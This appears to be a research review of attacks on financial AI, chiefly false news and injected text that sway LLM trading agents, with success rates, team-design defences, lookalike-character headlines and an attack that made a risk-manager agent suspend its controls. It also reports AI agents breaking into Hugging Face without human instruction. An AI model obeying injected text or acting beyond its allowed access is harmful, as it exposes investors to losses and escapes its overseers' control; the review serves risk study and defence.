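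The type of event also mattered. In a separate test of 990 runs, false regulatory news changed 67% of decisions, and vague claims about a stock's momentum changed 26%. Individual stories varied widely, with a rumour about export controls working 87% of the time and a reported regulatory investigation only 29%. Good news worked better than bad in every matched pair. Most of the agents owned nothing they could sell, so bad news often left their plan not to trade unchanged.

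In this test, 543 of the 990 attacks changed the agent's decision, and 87% of those led to the action the attacker wanted. The attacker therefore got that action in about 48% of all attempts. The 48% figure is the relevant one for an attacker who has bet on a price fall, because a decision that changes in the wrong direction doesn't help them.

Invented indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent would otherwise have done nothing, but only 12% when it was about to buy. This difference may be due more to the test than to the agent, because Wang and Saxena's example of such indicators predicts a rise, which would give an agent already about to buy no reason to change its order.

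Once the agent owned a stock, it always decided to sell, at a profit or at a loss, even without an attack. No attack changed that decision, but this was not a sign of resistance. A trend-following trader would normally keep a position that was doing well, so the agent seems a rather crude trader.

Ordinary instructions to trade conservatively gave the agent some protection. It changed 28% of its decisions under attack, compared with 70% when instructed to trade aggressively. The conservative instructions stopped every attack on three stocks, but attacks still succeeded 70% of the time on the two stocks the agent already planned to buy. News that named a different company changed only 7% of the agent's decisions.

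### How much the 62% says about real trading

The 62% applies only after the false text has reached the agent. Wang and Saxena put it there themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get a post past whatever ranking or filtering the agent's news service uses. They also tested whether adding other news would stop the attack. On three stocks, it still worked every time with up to 240 other headlines added. None of these headlines contradicted the false report, so the test does not show what the agent would do after a denial.

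Wang and Saxena's simulation includes no denials of false news, although its timing would often leave room for them. They chose a single call to a fast model on the grounds that news loses its trading value within seconds or minutes. Yet their agent works from daily prices, and its simulated orders execute at the next market opening. By then, a company would often have denied a false report of an arrest, as the Associated Press denied the 2013 tweet. Prices in the simulation also follow their historical path whatever the agent does.

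The main experiments placed the false item under a label that marked it as adversarial, which makes the 62% too low. When the researchers removed the label and put the item first among ordinary headlines, the success rate against GPT-4o-mini rose from 34% to 60% on a smaller set of attacks and stocks.

Genuine bad news, however, had no clear effect on whether trading agents sold a stock in one benchmark of trading performance. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) compared agents that saw headlines with agents that did not. Agents with headlines sold 31.4% of the stocks they owned that had bad news. Agents without headlines sold 31.2%, although they could not have known about the news. After pairing the runs, the estimated effect of the headlines was 1.3 percentage points, with a range that includes zero.

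The agents' reluctance to sell turned out well because the stocks with bad news beat the market by about 1% over the next 20 trading days. In a further test, giving the agents another company's headlines changed none of their risk measures.

Both results can be true, because most bad news is routine, while Wang and Saxena's strongest attacks used false reports of arrests and admissions of fraud. But given the benchmark, we can't assume that every false headline will influence every agent. The effect probably depends on how dramatic the claim is and how strongly the owner has told the agent to trade on news.

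### Larger and newer models

Wang and Saxena repeated five of their strongest attacks on two larger OpenAI models, using five stocks.

| Model | Single false fact | Invented indicators | All five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 20% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 60% | 45% |

They conclude that a larger model is not a defence, because GPT-5 did no better overall than GPT-4o. But false facts succeeded less than half as often against GPT-5, and never on the two stocks it had no plan to trade. Invented indicators fooled GPT-5 more often than they fooled either of the other models. Each figure for invented indicators comes from 15 runs, so the differences between models could partly reflect the choice of stocks.

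Unlabelled attacks also worked on models from other companies. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every false item that carried the adversarial label. Without the label, it changed 46% of its decisions, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite changed 72%. These rates are for the 12 attacks that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini, so randomly chosen attacks would probably succeed less often.

In their earlier review, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), Wang and Saxena tested three newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 108 market situations each, three times over. Half of the situations included an unsourced report of an accounting investigation. The price changes ranged from a 6% fall to a 6% rise, and the agent always owned 300 shares, sometimes at a loss. The three models responded differently to price changes alone, which is some evidence that agents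 built on different models would not all trade alike.

The review also examined 15 academic designs for trading agents. None both checked where a news item came from and compared it with other outlets' coverage.

### Teams of agents

Many trading systems divide work among several agents, such as a news analyst, a price-pattern analyst and a trader that makes the final decision. Wang and Saxena tested three arrangements on eight stocks. In the linear arrangement, a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, which reports to the trader. In the star, three analysts report to an aggregator, which writes a summary for the trader. In the debate, three analysts exchange views over two rounds, and the trader reads the whole discussion.

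| Arrangement | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% |
| Linear | 28% |
| Star | 9% |
| Debate | 74% |

The false story appeared in at least one analyst's output in every run, even in the star. The star's aggregator protected it by setting the story beside the other assessments and giving the trader a cautious summary. In the debate, the analysts often began repeating the story, so the trader received what looked like agreement among three sources.

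The star's 9% is promising, but the test could not show whether the star also ignores true breaking news. A system that disregarded every sudden report, true or false, would also have scored well. Without an attack, the star traded only one stock in eight, but the single agent traded just as rarely, so the star was not unusually passive on ordinary days. To find out whether it acts on real urgent news, the researchers would need to test it with some.

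Na and colleagues found that a vote among agents protects against a deceived one only when the honest agents agree. Their study covered bitcoin and four large technology and car companies in early 2026. In one design, three analysts vote and the majority decides. An analyst deceived into voting to buy is outvoted if both honest analysts vote to hold, but completes a majority if one of them already wants to buy.

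With GPT-4.1, false news aimed at making the system buy succeeded on 44.2% of the days when it would not otherwise have bought. At least one honest analyst already favoured buying on 44.6% of those days. False news aimed at making the system sell, which it almost never did on its own, succeeded less than 1% of the time. With a second model, Qwen3, the ranking of the designs changed with the type of attack and whether it aimed to make the system buy or sell.

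The most successful attack in the same study targeted the risk manager, the agent that made the final decision. Text that claimed authority to suspend its risk controls led it to make the decision the attacker wanted at least 95% of the time. This attacker could tamper with what the risk manager read inside the system, as an insider might. An outsider who can only publish posts lacks that access, so the figure does not show how effective false news would be.

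In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied the threat from negative social-media posts. They simulated trading in Apple shares during November 2021, with hostile posts making up 15% to 75% of those the system read. A single agent's return for the month fell by 5 to 6 percentage points, and an ordinary team's fell by 0.6 to 4.4 points.

Two redesigned teams lost at most 1.3 points. In one team, a coordinator had to argue for buying, another had to argue for selling, and a third combined their arguments. In the other, three coordinators each compared a different pair of analysts' reports, and a fourth gave less weight to any view that differed from the others. The results were similar on a second model.

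The design of Sua and colleagues' simulation favours teams, because the attacker could reach only the social-media analyst and the news and company accounts stayed genuine. Wang and Saxena's analysts all read the same feed, including the false item, which may explain why their debate offered so little protection. Rumours on social media often reach news sites too, so the channels in a real system may be less independent than in the simulation.

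### Hidden characters, edited stories and tampered feeds

Attacks through text predate trading agents. IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* describes a simulated attack on three academic models that predict share prices partly from tweets. A \$10,000 portfolio fell to \$7,000 over two years without the attack and to \$3,800 with it. The researchers said trading firms probably did not use these particular models.

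In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) altered headlines so that a program would read them differently from a person. One method used lookalike characters. A Cyrillic letter can look exactly like a Latin one but has a different code, so a program may fail to recognise a company name. Another method added text that the page does not display.

The altered headlines were given to nine models that judge whether news is good or bad, each inside a system that also forecast prices. In the worst case, changing a single day's headlines lowered the annual return by 17.7 percentage points, according to Wang and Saxena, which would reduce a 20% return to 2.3%. This attack is easier to detect than ordinary false news because software can search for mixed alphabets and hidden text without knowing whether the story is true.

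*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that edits genuine news, for instance by changing a number or reversing a cause. The program keeps only versions that stay close to the original and that a detector is unlikely to flag, and it learns from which edits changed the target trading agent's decisions. Over 60 days of bitcoin trading, it changed 16 of the agent's 60 decisions (26.67%).

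Besides using news, the program changed the agent's own instructions to encourage habits such as overconfidence, which someone who can only publish articles could not do. Without the changes to the instructions, it altered 14 decisions.

Liu and colleagues then tested a defence that gave the agent a summary of recent prices and of what had followed similar periods in the past. The number of changed decisions fell from 16 to 11, but the share of false items among the articles the agent retrieved also fell, from 69% to 42%. The agent may have read fewer false stories without getting better at resisting them.

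*TradeTrap* (2025) planted coordinated fake news in the sources that two stock-trading agents used. One agent adapted its strategy to the news. With fake news added, it earned 5.26%, less than the 7.81% it earned with no news and the 11.59% it earned with genuine news. The other agent followed a more fixed procedure and earned 5.83% under attack, close to its normal return. The reported annualised returns imply that the test lasted only about a month, so a few trades could account for these differences.

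| Study | How the attack enters | What it tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | One visible false item in the news | Single agent, 15 stocks | 62% of decisions changed |
| Rizvani and colleagues | Invisible changes to one day's headlines | Nine sentiment models with a price forecast | Annual return down by up to 17.7 points |
| Liu and colleagues | Edited news and altered instructions | One agent, 60 days of bitcoin | 27% of decisions changed |
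| *TradeTrap* | Coordinated fake news | Two agents, American stocks | Return down from 11.59% to 5.26% for one, little change for the other |
| Na and colleagues | False news, hidden instructions or a compromised agent | Teams of agents, five assets | 19% to 30% of decisions turned to the attacker's choice through outside text |
| Sua and colleagues | Negative social-media posts | Single agent and teams, Apple for one month | Return down 5 to 6 points for a single agent, at most 1.3 for the two redesigned teams |

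The attacks can't be ranked by the percentage of decisions they changed, because the studies count changes differently. Wang and Saxena count any change, as do Liu and colleagues, while Na and colleagues count a change only when it produces the decision the attacker wanted. The studies also use different amounts of false material, from a single item in one to more than two-thirds of everything the agent retrieved in another.

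### From a changed decision to a loss

An attack can change many decisions without costing the victim anything. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the agent earned 23.5% with genuine news and 22.3% under their attack. Three rival attacks also changed its decisions, but it earned between 40% and 53% under them. Na and colleagues attacked through news and social media, and a typical successful attack did not change the final value of a \$100,000 portfolio. The portfolio could not sell short, so an order to sell a stock it did not own had no effect.

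The damage from planted posts depends largely on the direction of the market. Apple's shares rose in November 2021, so the negative posts that Sua and colleagues planted cost the agents a gain. In a falling market, the same posts might have saved them money. GPT-4o-mini and the other model in that study were also trained on text written after 2021, so they may have known something about how Apple's shares performed. Na and colleagues avoided this problem by using only data from after their models were trained.

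Wang and Saxena simulated daily attacks on six stocks over two months, with \$10,000 of the investor's money and \$10,000 of borrowed money. Each attack that pushed the agent to buy made it commit about \$16,000. Agents under constant pressure to buy ended up \$1,309 better off on average than agents left alone, mostly because one stock rose strongly. They also took more risk, and their portfolios' largest fall from a peak was 7.9 percentage points deeper. Agents under pressure to sell ended up \$309 worse off.

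An attacker also has to trade to profit, for instance by buying a stock before the agents do and selling it to them at a higher price. Regulators already treat spreading false news for this purpose as market manipulation. Wang and Saxena roughly estimate the gain at \$10 for each agent that reads the post, so the scheme would need to reach many agents.

Suppose 1,000 agents read the same false report and each buy \$16,000 of the same stock, for a total of \$16 million. If \$8 billion of the stock trades on a normal day, their orders are 0.2% of that and the price may barely move. If only \$20 million trades, their orders are 80% and the price could jump. A false report that makes agents sell a thinly traded stock could also push its price down far enough to force funds that own it to sell.

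The calculation assumes that all 1,000 agents react alike, which Wang and Saxena consider likely because many agents use the same feeds and a few similar models. Their own results suggest a less uniform response. The models they tested with unlabelled attacks changed 46% to 72% of their decisions, and the reference agent's response varied greatly with its trading mode and existing plan. Nobody has published a count of how many retail agents read the same sources, so the size of the combined order is unknown.

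## How often these attacks happen and what they cost

Experiments can measure how often an attack works, but estimating how often criminals try it requires records of real incidents, and few of those are public for financial models.

The number of attacks also depends on the definition. If it includes every applicant who overstates their income when a machine-learning model scores the application, attacks on credit models happen every day. Most warnings concern a narrower kind, which an attacker designs against a particular model using gradients or many test queries, and these attacks may be very rare.

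### Five kinds of evidence

| Evidence | Examples | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed attacks on a financial machine-learning model | The March 2025 claim discussed below, if someone proved it | Whether there have been many, or any |
| Confirmed manipulation of other systems or whole markets | Timber Hill, Sarao, the 2013 tweet | Whether it deceived a learning model |
| Laboratory results | Orders that mislead a price model, false news for a trading agent | How often anyone tries it |
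| Surveys of concern | Firms that call data poisoning a top risk | Whether the concern reflects real incidents |
| Warnings | Statements by central banks and think tanks | How likely the harm is |

Timber Hill, Sarao and the 2013 tweet are all real cases, but none is a confirmed attack on a machine-learning model.

To confirm such an attack, an investigator would have to prove that someone altered the data on purpose and that the alteration changed the model's output. Prosecutors rarely need to prove the second part. In a spoofing case, they have to show what the trader intended, not what kind of program traded against him. Court records can therefore document a lot of manipulation without showing how many learning models it affected. Only a systematic search of incident databases, enforcement records and company disclosures could show whether the first row of the table is empty.

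Confirmed cases are most likely to come from identity checks, because the bank keeps a recording that it can examine later, while a trading firm usually has only a series of losing trades as evidence.

Surveys measure perceived risk rather than the frequency or cost of attacks. Bloomberg Law found that asset managers and hedge funds using AI for trading or compliance see poisoning as a top risk, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic*, a news report on data poisoning. Compliance leaders warned that "a few hundred bad documents could move billions in assets". The backdoor experiment by Souly and colleagues used a similar number of documents, 250, but involved no financial task, so the billions are the compliance leaders' own extrapolation.

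Twice a year the Bank of England asks financial firms and some large companies what they think threatens the British financial system. *Systemic Risk Survey Results* (2026), for the first half of the year, draws on 57 firms, 66% of those asked, and gives every answer equal weight. In the Bank's December 2025 report, a record number of respondents named cyber attacks among the biggest risks, according to The Independent's *Cyber attacks among biggest risks to financial stability, Bank chief warns* (2025). Attackers had hit Jaguar Land Rover and Marks & Spencer that year, and attacks on companies outside finance can alarm banks even if the banks' own systems have not become less safe.

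### The claim about March 2025

The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, made the most specific claim of a real attack in its June 2026 article *Agentic AI opens the door to weaponizing financial systems*. According to the article, several Western financial institutions detected unusual algorithmic trading in March 2025, "suggesting" that poisoning attacks had subtly altered data inputs and market signals. The attacks supposedly distorted models' predictions, created small arbitrage opportunities (chances to profit from price differences) and undermined confidence in risk models.

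The text names no institution, regulator or source for the episode, and says the details remain confidential. General web and news searches found no independent account of it. The next sentence still treats the episode as demonstrating that attacks on financial models are now a form of warfare, which is a much stronger claim than the earlier "suggesting".

It isn't clear that the article describes poisoning at all, since it doesn't say whether any firm trained a model on the altered signals.

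Strange trading at several firms at once also has simpler explanations. American share prices fell that month as investors worried about tariffs, and models trained on calmer markets tend to forecast badly when conditions change. Crowded positions could also be the cause, as in August 2007. An attacker could poison several firms' models at once only by corrupting a supplier the firms share or influencing the market data their models all train on.

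The institutions could test the claim, but the article mentions no such test. If someone had tampered with a data feed, its prices would differ from the exchange's own records. If someone had poisoned the training data, a model retrained without the suspect records should behave normally again. If someone had used misleading orders, the exchange would know which accounts placed them.

The technical support for the claim is that a universal perturbation can fool trading models in both white-box and black-box settings. This matches the two 2021 experiments on share prices, neither of which involved live trading. It makes such an attack conceivable but doesn't show that one took place in March 2025. The claim could still be true, since a bank that found poisoned data might well keep quiet about it, but it remains unverified until someone names a firm or publishes the data.

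### What official bodies say, and on what evidence

The most recent official warnings are mainly about criminals who use AI to break into banks, rather than criminals who deceive the banks' own models. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board listed four ways AI could make the financial system more vulnerable: cyber attacks, dependence on a few suppliers, markets that move together, and weaknesses in models and data.

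In a 2026 letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, quoted in The Western Journal's *AI-Powered Cyber Attacks Could Soon Devastate the Banking System*, the board's chair, Andrew Bailey, called the possible effect of frontier AI (the most capable current models) on cyber risk "the most immediate concern". He wrote that such models "may have the ability" to change the speed, scale and economics of that risk.

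In the letter, Bailey identified the most immediate danger from frontier AI, but he did not rank AI above every other threat to the financial system. The Western Journal also quotes a social-media post that overstates the letter by claiming that the board had named AI its number one risk.

The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* found that rapid advances in frontier AI had increased cyber and operational risks. In the next edition, published on 26 November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee called these risks "a more prominent threat to financial stability". It cited more sophisticated AI agents, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), and recent incidents that showed how hard agents are to control. "More prominent" means the threat has grown, but it doesn't indicate how likely an attack is.

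The November report also gives a real example of crowding. Many hedge funds use borrowed money to follow similar strategies in several countries' government bonds. Market contacts told the Bank that funds reducing these positions had helped push up French bond yields, though with little effect on other markets, including Britain's. The report attributes none of this to an attacker or to machine learning.

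The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which watches for threats to the European Union's financial system, is more alarmed. Its *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) finds a structural increase in cyber risk, for which no fully effective set of safeguards yet exists. But it acknowledges that data on real-world use are limited. The available evidence consistently shows that frontier AI models can find large numbers of software flaws, many of them serious, but not how often criminals have used the models against banks. The ESRB presents three ways an attack might unfold, "without any implied likelihood".

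The International Monetary Fund's warning of May 2026 is also conditional. Slashdot's *IMF Warns New AI Models Risk 'Systemic' Shock To Finance* quotes the Fund as saying that extreme losses from a cyber incident "could trigger funding strains" and raise doubts about firms' solvency, but the quoted warning doesn't include an estimate of how likely such an incident is.

Officials rely largely on indirect measures and simulations to assess harm through trading. Arab 48's *القرار للوكلاء* (2026), a news article in Arabic, reports that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned in 2024 that AI trading could increase volatility when markets are under stress. IMF data show that the share of algorithmic-trading patent applications with AI-related content rose from 19% in 2017 to more than 50% each year since 2020. Patent applications show what firms hope to build, which may differ a good deal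 from what they use.

Arab 48 also describes simulations that the European Central Bank published in May 2026, in which AI agents acted as investors who could withdraw their money from a fund. Under some conditions, every agent trained by Q-learning withdrew even though the economic fundamentals were strong. Agents built on large language models were less likely to withdraw when fundamentals were strong, but were harder to predict when fundamentals were middling. The simulations show how agents behave together, but they don't estimate how often someone might provoke a run on a fund on purpose.

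### Why the true number could be higher

Before the public hears of an attack, the victim has to notice that something is wrong, work out that an attack caused it, and disclose it:

$$\text{reported attacks} = N \times d \times i \times r$$

Here $N$ is the true number of attacks, $d$ is the share in which the firm notices a problem, $i$ is the share of those it correctly identifies, and $r$ is the share of identified attacks that it makes public. Suppose there are 100 attacks. If firms notice 20%, identify a quarter of those and disclose a fifth of those identified, the public hears of one. The public would also hear of one if there were only five attacks and firms noticed 80%, identified half of those and disclosed half of those identified. Nobody has measured $d$, $i$ or $r$, so one public report is consistent with either total.

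For a trading firm, $d$ could be very low, because losses from an attack look like bad forecasts. Suppose a fund earns 0.04% a day on average, its daily return typically swings by 1%, and an attack halves the average to 0.02%. After $n$ days, the uncertainty in the average return is $1\%/\sqrt{n}$. A common standard for a clear result is a difference of twice the uncertainty, and the missing 0.02% would meet it only after 10,000 days, or about 40 years of trading.

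A fund that spreads its money over many small, unrelated bets would notice much sooner. If its daily swings were only 0.1%, 100 days would be enough. Even then it would know only that its profits had fallen, and strategies often stop working without any interference.

Lenders face a milder version of the problem. Out of 10,000 loans that each have a 4% chance of default, about 400 should default, but chance typically moves that number up or down by about 20. An extra 30 defaults caused by a successful deception would therefore be hard to notice.

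Firms that find an attack have reasons to keep it quiet, since disclosure can frighten clients and show other attackers where the model is weak. Attempted cyberattacks on hedge funds in August 2026 give some idea of how firms handle disclosure, although these were ordinary intrusion attempts and not attacks on models. The Straits Times' *Major hedge funds targeted in wave of attempted cyberattacks* reports that criminals targeted Point72, Two Sigma and Citadel with voice phishing, which means imitating voices to trick employees into giving access. Point72 told its investors, but unnamed people made that message public, and the firm declined to comment. Two Sigma, which said it had stopped the attempt, issued a statement. Firms may well be more willing to talk about attacks they have defeated.

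Even a disclosed attack may not appear in the statistics as an attack on a model. A false income on a loan form counts as application fraud, and misleading orders count as market manipulation, whether they deceive a person or a program. Unless the authorities also record what kind of system the offender deceived, nobody can later identify which cases involved models.

Enforcement records will miss more cases if AI agents break the rules without human instructions. Joseph Hall, a lawyer at Davis Polk, asks in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* what could replace proof of intent if no person is behind a financial crime. He was responding to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company without human instruction. If prosecutors can't show intent, a similar incident on an exchange might never become a spoofing case.

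A period without reported attacks is poor evidence of safety, because banks may not recognise or report the attacks they suffer. Suppose 100 banks each go two years without a confirmed attack, giving 200 bank-years. If banks recognised and reported every attack, the rule of three (three divided by the number of observations) would put the rate below 0.015 attacks per bank per year with 95% confidence. If they reported only one attack in a hundred, that upper limit would be 1.5 attacks per bank per year.

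### Why the danger could be smaller than it sounds

Many of the strongest laboratory attacks require something few outsiders have, such as the model's parameters, its training data or control of a price feed. In March 2019 Michelle Cantos, in an analysis that HSToday republished, judged the risk of disruptive attacks on financial AI to be low because attackers had limited access to the technology. She expected such attacks to become more likely as AI tools in finance, and methods for exploiting them, became more common. Access to the technology is less limited now, since anyone can download capable models, but the need for access to a particular firm's model and data is still a real obstacle.

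Criminals who can alter a bank's training records usually have better options than poisoning its models. They may also be able to steal customers' data, lock the bank's systems and demand a ransom, or redirect payments, all of which can pay off quickly. Poisoning is slower, and the intruder still needs a way to profit from the model's mistakes. Thieves who can take assets directly have little need to distort a model's forecasts. The Atlantic Council cites figures showing that hackers linked to North Korea stole more than \$2 billion in crypto assets in 2025, about \$1.5 billion of it from the exchange Bybit.

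An unprofitable attack might still appeal to an attacker who wants disruption more than money. The Atlantic Council argues that hostile states could attack financial models to weaken confidence in an opponent's markets. Those states might accept a loss on the trades. This plausible motive is the best reason not to dismiss attacks that look unprofitable, but it doesn't show that any such attack has happened.

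Attacks also weaken over time. The false price feed that Nehemya and colleagues tested generally became less effective over six weeks, and a firm can unknowingly make an attack useless by changing its model or its inputs. Attackers who trade on an exchange leave records under their own accounts, and prosecutors can use those records to convict them years later, as they did with Sarao.

Some people who describe the danger have a financial interest in it. Vinod Paul, who runs a company that sells cybersecurity services to hedge funds, estimates in the Straits Times report that attackers who could once target 50 firms can now target 1,000. The estimate may be right, but it is one executive's impression, and it counts the firms attackers can target, not those they break into.

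### From a success rate to an expected loss

Suppose a bank wants to know what an attack will cost it in an average year. In the simplest case, the answer is

$$\text{expected loss} = n \times a \times s \times u \times v$$

where the laboratory supplies only $s$, the attack success rate. The other numbers are the attempts made in a year, $n$, the share that reach the model, $a$, the share of wrong decisions that the bank fails to stop or reverse, $u$, and the average loss from each, $v$. Take the 62% that Wang and Saxena measured for false information, and combine it with low and high guesses for the rest:

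| | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 10 | 1,000 |
| Share that reach the model | 1% | 50% |
| Success rate once there | 62% | 62% |
| Share not stopped or reversed | 10% | 90% |
| Average loss | \$1,000 | \$100,000 |
| Expected yearly loss | \$6.20 | \$27.9 million |

The high answer is 4.5 million times the low one. These guesses are illustrative, but no published study narrows them much. If a better experiment showed that the true success rate was 31%, both answers would halve, but the high one would still be 4.5 million times the low one. A bank would learn more by counting how many suspicious items reach its model than by measuring the success rate more precisely.

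Multiplying the numbers also assumes that they don't affect each other, but in practice they do. A bigger theft is more likely to attract attention, so $u$ tends to fall as $v$ rises. Attackers choose the firms they expect to have the most success against, so a success rate measured on randomly chosen targets may be too low. If a firm installs an effective defence, attackers may stop trying, which lowers $n$ as well as $s$.

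If $s$ counts changed decisions, as it does in many of these studies, then $v$ has to include lucky mistakes and can be negative. Some of the mistakes in the experiment by Liu and colleagues were lucky in this way.

Rare disasters make the average cost even harder to estimate. Suppose 999 attacks cost \$1,000 each and one costs \$100 million. The average is about \$101,000, but a firm whose records miss the largest one would estimate \$1,000. An estimate based on a few years of incident data, even complete data, could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

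### How AI-assisted hacking changes the cost

An attacker who has to break into a firm before tampering with its data can expect to earn roughly

$$\text{profit} = pG - c - qF$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $G$ is the gain, $c$ is the cost of the attack, $q$ is the chance of getting caught and $F$ is the penalty. Take a 40% chance of gaining \$100,000, a cost of \$20,000, and a 5% chance of a \$500,000 penalty. The expected result is a loss of \$5,000, so a rational criminal wouldn't bother. If AI tools cut the cost to \$2,000, the same attack has an expected profit of \$13,000. The attack on the model has not improved at all, but it is now worth trying.

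There is good evidence that AI is reducing the effort needed to break into a company's network. The ESRB cites a UK AI Security Institute test that simulates a 32-step attack, from first reconnaissance to complete control of the network. The ESRB says this attack would take a person about 20 hours. Models released at the end of 2025 completed 34% of it on average. By July 2026, the latest models could complete every step on the same budget.

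Firms also have less time to repair their software. After a supplier publishes a fix, an attacker can study it to find the flaw it repairs, then attack firms that haven't installed it. The ESRB expects AI to shorten the time firms have to install a fix from weeks to hours. Banks usually test a change before installing it because a faulty update can stop payments. Small banks are likely to struggle most, since some defence costs are about the same for banks of any size.

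Officials disagree about whether better AI helps attackers or defenders more. The ESRB expects attackers to have a "decisive" advantage in the short to medium term. The Bank of England's July report found the answer unclear, according to teiss' *Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI*. The answer depends partly on who can use the best models. Developers have restricted access to their strongest hacking tools, but UK Finance, the banks' trade association, cites evidence from the AI Security Institute that open-weight models may be only four to eight months behind. Defenders with early access therefore have a short lead in which to find and fix their own flaws.

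Figures for real attacks provide less information about AI than these tests do. Oakes, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recorded more than 200 nationally significant incidents in 2025, up from 89 in 2024. The count covers the whole economy and includes attacks made without AI. A 2024 Verizon review of data breaches, summarised in the Florence School of Banking and Finance's *Navigating AI security*, found that attackers' use of AI was growing but was less widespread than some feared. The review predates the models that the ESRB is worried about.

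Developers download models and datasets from Hugging Face's website, so an intruder who secretly changed those files could poison models at many firms at once. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the company during a security test. According to Hugging Face's statement, quoted in The Western Journal, the intrusion reached internal systems, but the only customer content accessed was five datasets that seemed to relate to hacking exercises. The statement describes no changes to data, but the incident shows that AI agents can break into a company that other firms rely on for training data.

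After breaking into a network, the attacker still has to find the relevant records, change them without causing an obvious error, wait for the firm to retrain its model, and profit from the result. AI may help with some of these steps too, but a test of network intrusion doesn't measure that. Cheaper hacking matters most for attacks on training databases, brokers and price feeds. It makes little difference to someone who fills in a false loan form, places orders on an exchange or posts a rumour, because these attacks don't require breaking in.

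### Deepfake fraud against people

The largest published losses linked to AI come from fraud against people. Arab 48 reports that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI. The Atlantic Council reports that the centre attributes \$893 million in losses to AI-enabled schemes, and that the FBI considers this an underestimate. If both figures cover the same complaints, the average loss was about \$40,000, although a few very large thefts could have raised this average well above what most victims lost.

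These figures include more than deepfakes, since criminals can also use AI to write messages or invent identities. They also depend on whether victims think AI was involved. A victim may report an AI imitation of a relative's voice as an ordinary scam, or blame AI for a call from a human impersonator.

An estimate of losses from attacks on financial models should include only the part of the \$893 million from complaints that show the criminal deceived a model, for example by getting a cloned voice past a bank's automated check. Some crimes deceive both a model and a person, such as when a thief opens an account with a synthetic face and then persuades a victim to pay into it. Recording the full loss both as an attack on a model and as a fraud against a person would count it twice.

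AI agents that shop and pay for people will make it harder to count attacks on models separately from consumer fraud. In September 2026, according to Arab 48, banks including NatWest, Bank of America, ING and Capital One warned that these agents were developing faster than the rules that protect consumers. One of their concerns was that a scam could deceive the agent itself. Research published that July by the Financial Conduct Authority suggests that about 11 million British adults are potential users of AI that acts independently towards goals they set. If a criminal tricks such an agent into paying a fake shop, the customer loses the money, and a complaint form that covers only the customer's loss would record the attack on the model as consumer fraud.

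## How firms and supervisors defend against these attacks

A firm can defend a model against attack before training it, when an input arrives, or before acting on its output. Limits on the model's actions matter most when the other defences fail, because they cap the loss even if nobody notices the attack.

### Protecting the training data

A provenance record shows where each piece of training data came from, who supplied it and what the firm has changed since. In its June 2026 draft of sound practices, the Financial Stability Board recommends documenting the origin of data on collection and every later change to it. To help detect unrecorded edits, a firm can also store a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. Provenance records also speed up repairs, because a bank that discovers a corrupt supplier can remove that supplier's data and retrain.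 But they don't show whether the original information was true, so they won't catch a false income on a loan form. Some vendors also won't disclose where their data came from, and the bank may then have to rely on a review of the vendor's controls.

Outlier filtering removes unusual records from the training data. In the fraud example with a \$150 threshold, suppose legitimate payments average \$50 with a standard deviation of \$40, and the bank drops any payment labelled legitimate that is more than three standard deviations above the average. The cutoff is \$170, so the filter removes the mislabelled \$250 frauds.

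The filter fails if the bank calculates its cutoff from data that is already poisoned. If \$250 frauds make up 10% of the group, the average rises to \$70, the standard deviation to about \$71 and the cutoff to about \$283, so all the frauds stay in. The bank can avoid this problem by calculating the cutoff from older, checked data or by using the median, which a minority of extreme records can barely move.

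Even a sound filter only limits the damage. If the false records were \$165 payments, they would pass the \$170 cutoff, and a 10% share of them would raise the fraud threshold by \$5.75 instead of \$10. The filter would also miss the backdoor that Tajalli and colleagues designed, because the backdoor's trigger keeps each record close to common values. Filtering also harms honest customers who make unusual purchases. If the bank removes their large payments from the training data, the model has no examples from which to learn that such payments can be legitimate.

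Holding back recent labels from training gives victims time to report fraud. Suppose a bank suffers 1,000 card frauds a month, and cardholders dispute 60% of them within a month and 95% within four. If the bank trains on last month's payments straight away, 400 frauds are labelled as legitimate, compared with 50 if it waits four months. But waiting also means the model is trained without examples of the newest scams.

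A bank can limit the drawbacks of waiting by using confirmed frauds immediately and holding back only undisputed payments. It then has to correct for the excess of frauds in its recent records and check the disputes, since a dishonest customer can report a genuine purchase as fraud. Waiting does little against money laundering, which may never prompt a complaint.

Before releasing a new model, a firm can compare it with an older one on cases that people have checked by hand. The older model should be a fixed version from well before the latest round of retraining, because slow poisoning, as in the experiment by Zhan and colleagues, may barely change a model from one round to the next. The Financial Stability Board adds that the comparison is most helpful when the other model uses different data or methods, since two models trained on the same bad records may make the same errors.

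The board describes a large bank that tested a machine-learning model for its trading business against its existing, simpler model. The new model did not consistently perform better, and its training data did not represent the data it would process in use. The bank postponed the release and kept the old model. Nobody had attacked the bank, but the same test could catch poisoning that lowers overall performance. It would probably miss a backdoor unless the test cases happened to contain the trigger. Keeping an old model usable costs money, and the board warns that returning to an earlier version is difficult or impossible for some AI systems.

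### Checking live inputs

In the standard form of adversarial training, the developer solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

For each training case, the inner step searches for the change of at most $\varepsilon$ that causes the largest error. The outer step then adjusts the model to minimize its error on those altered cases. If the inner step takes ten small moves, training needs roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

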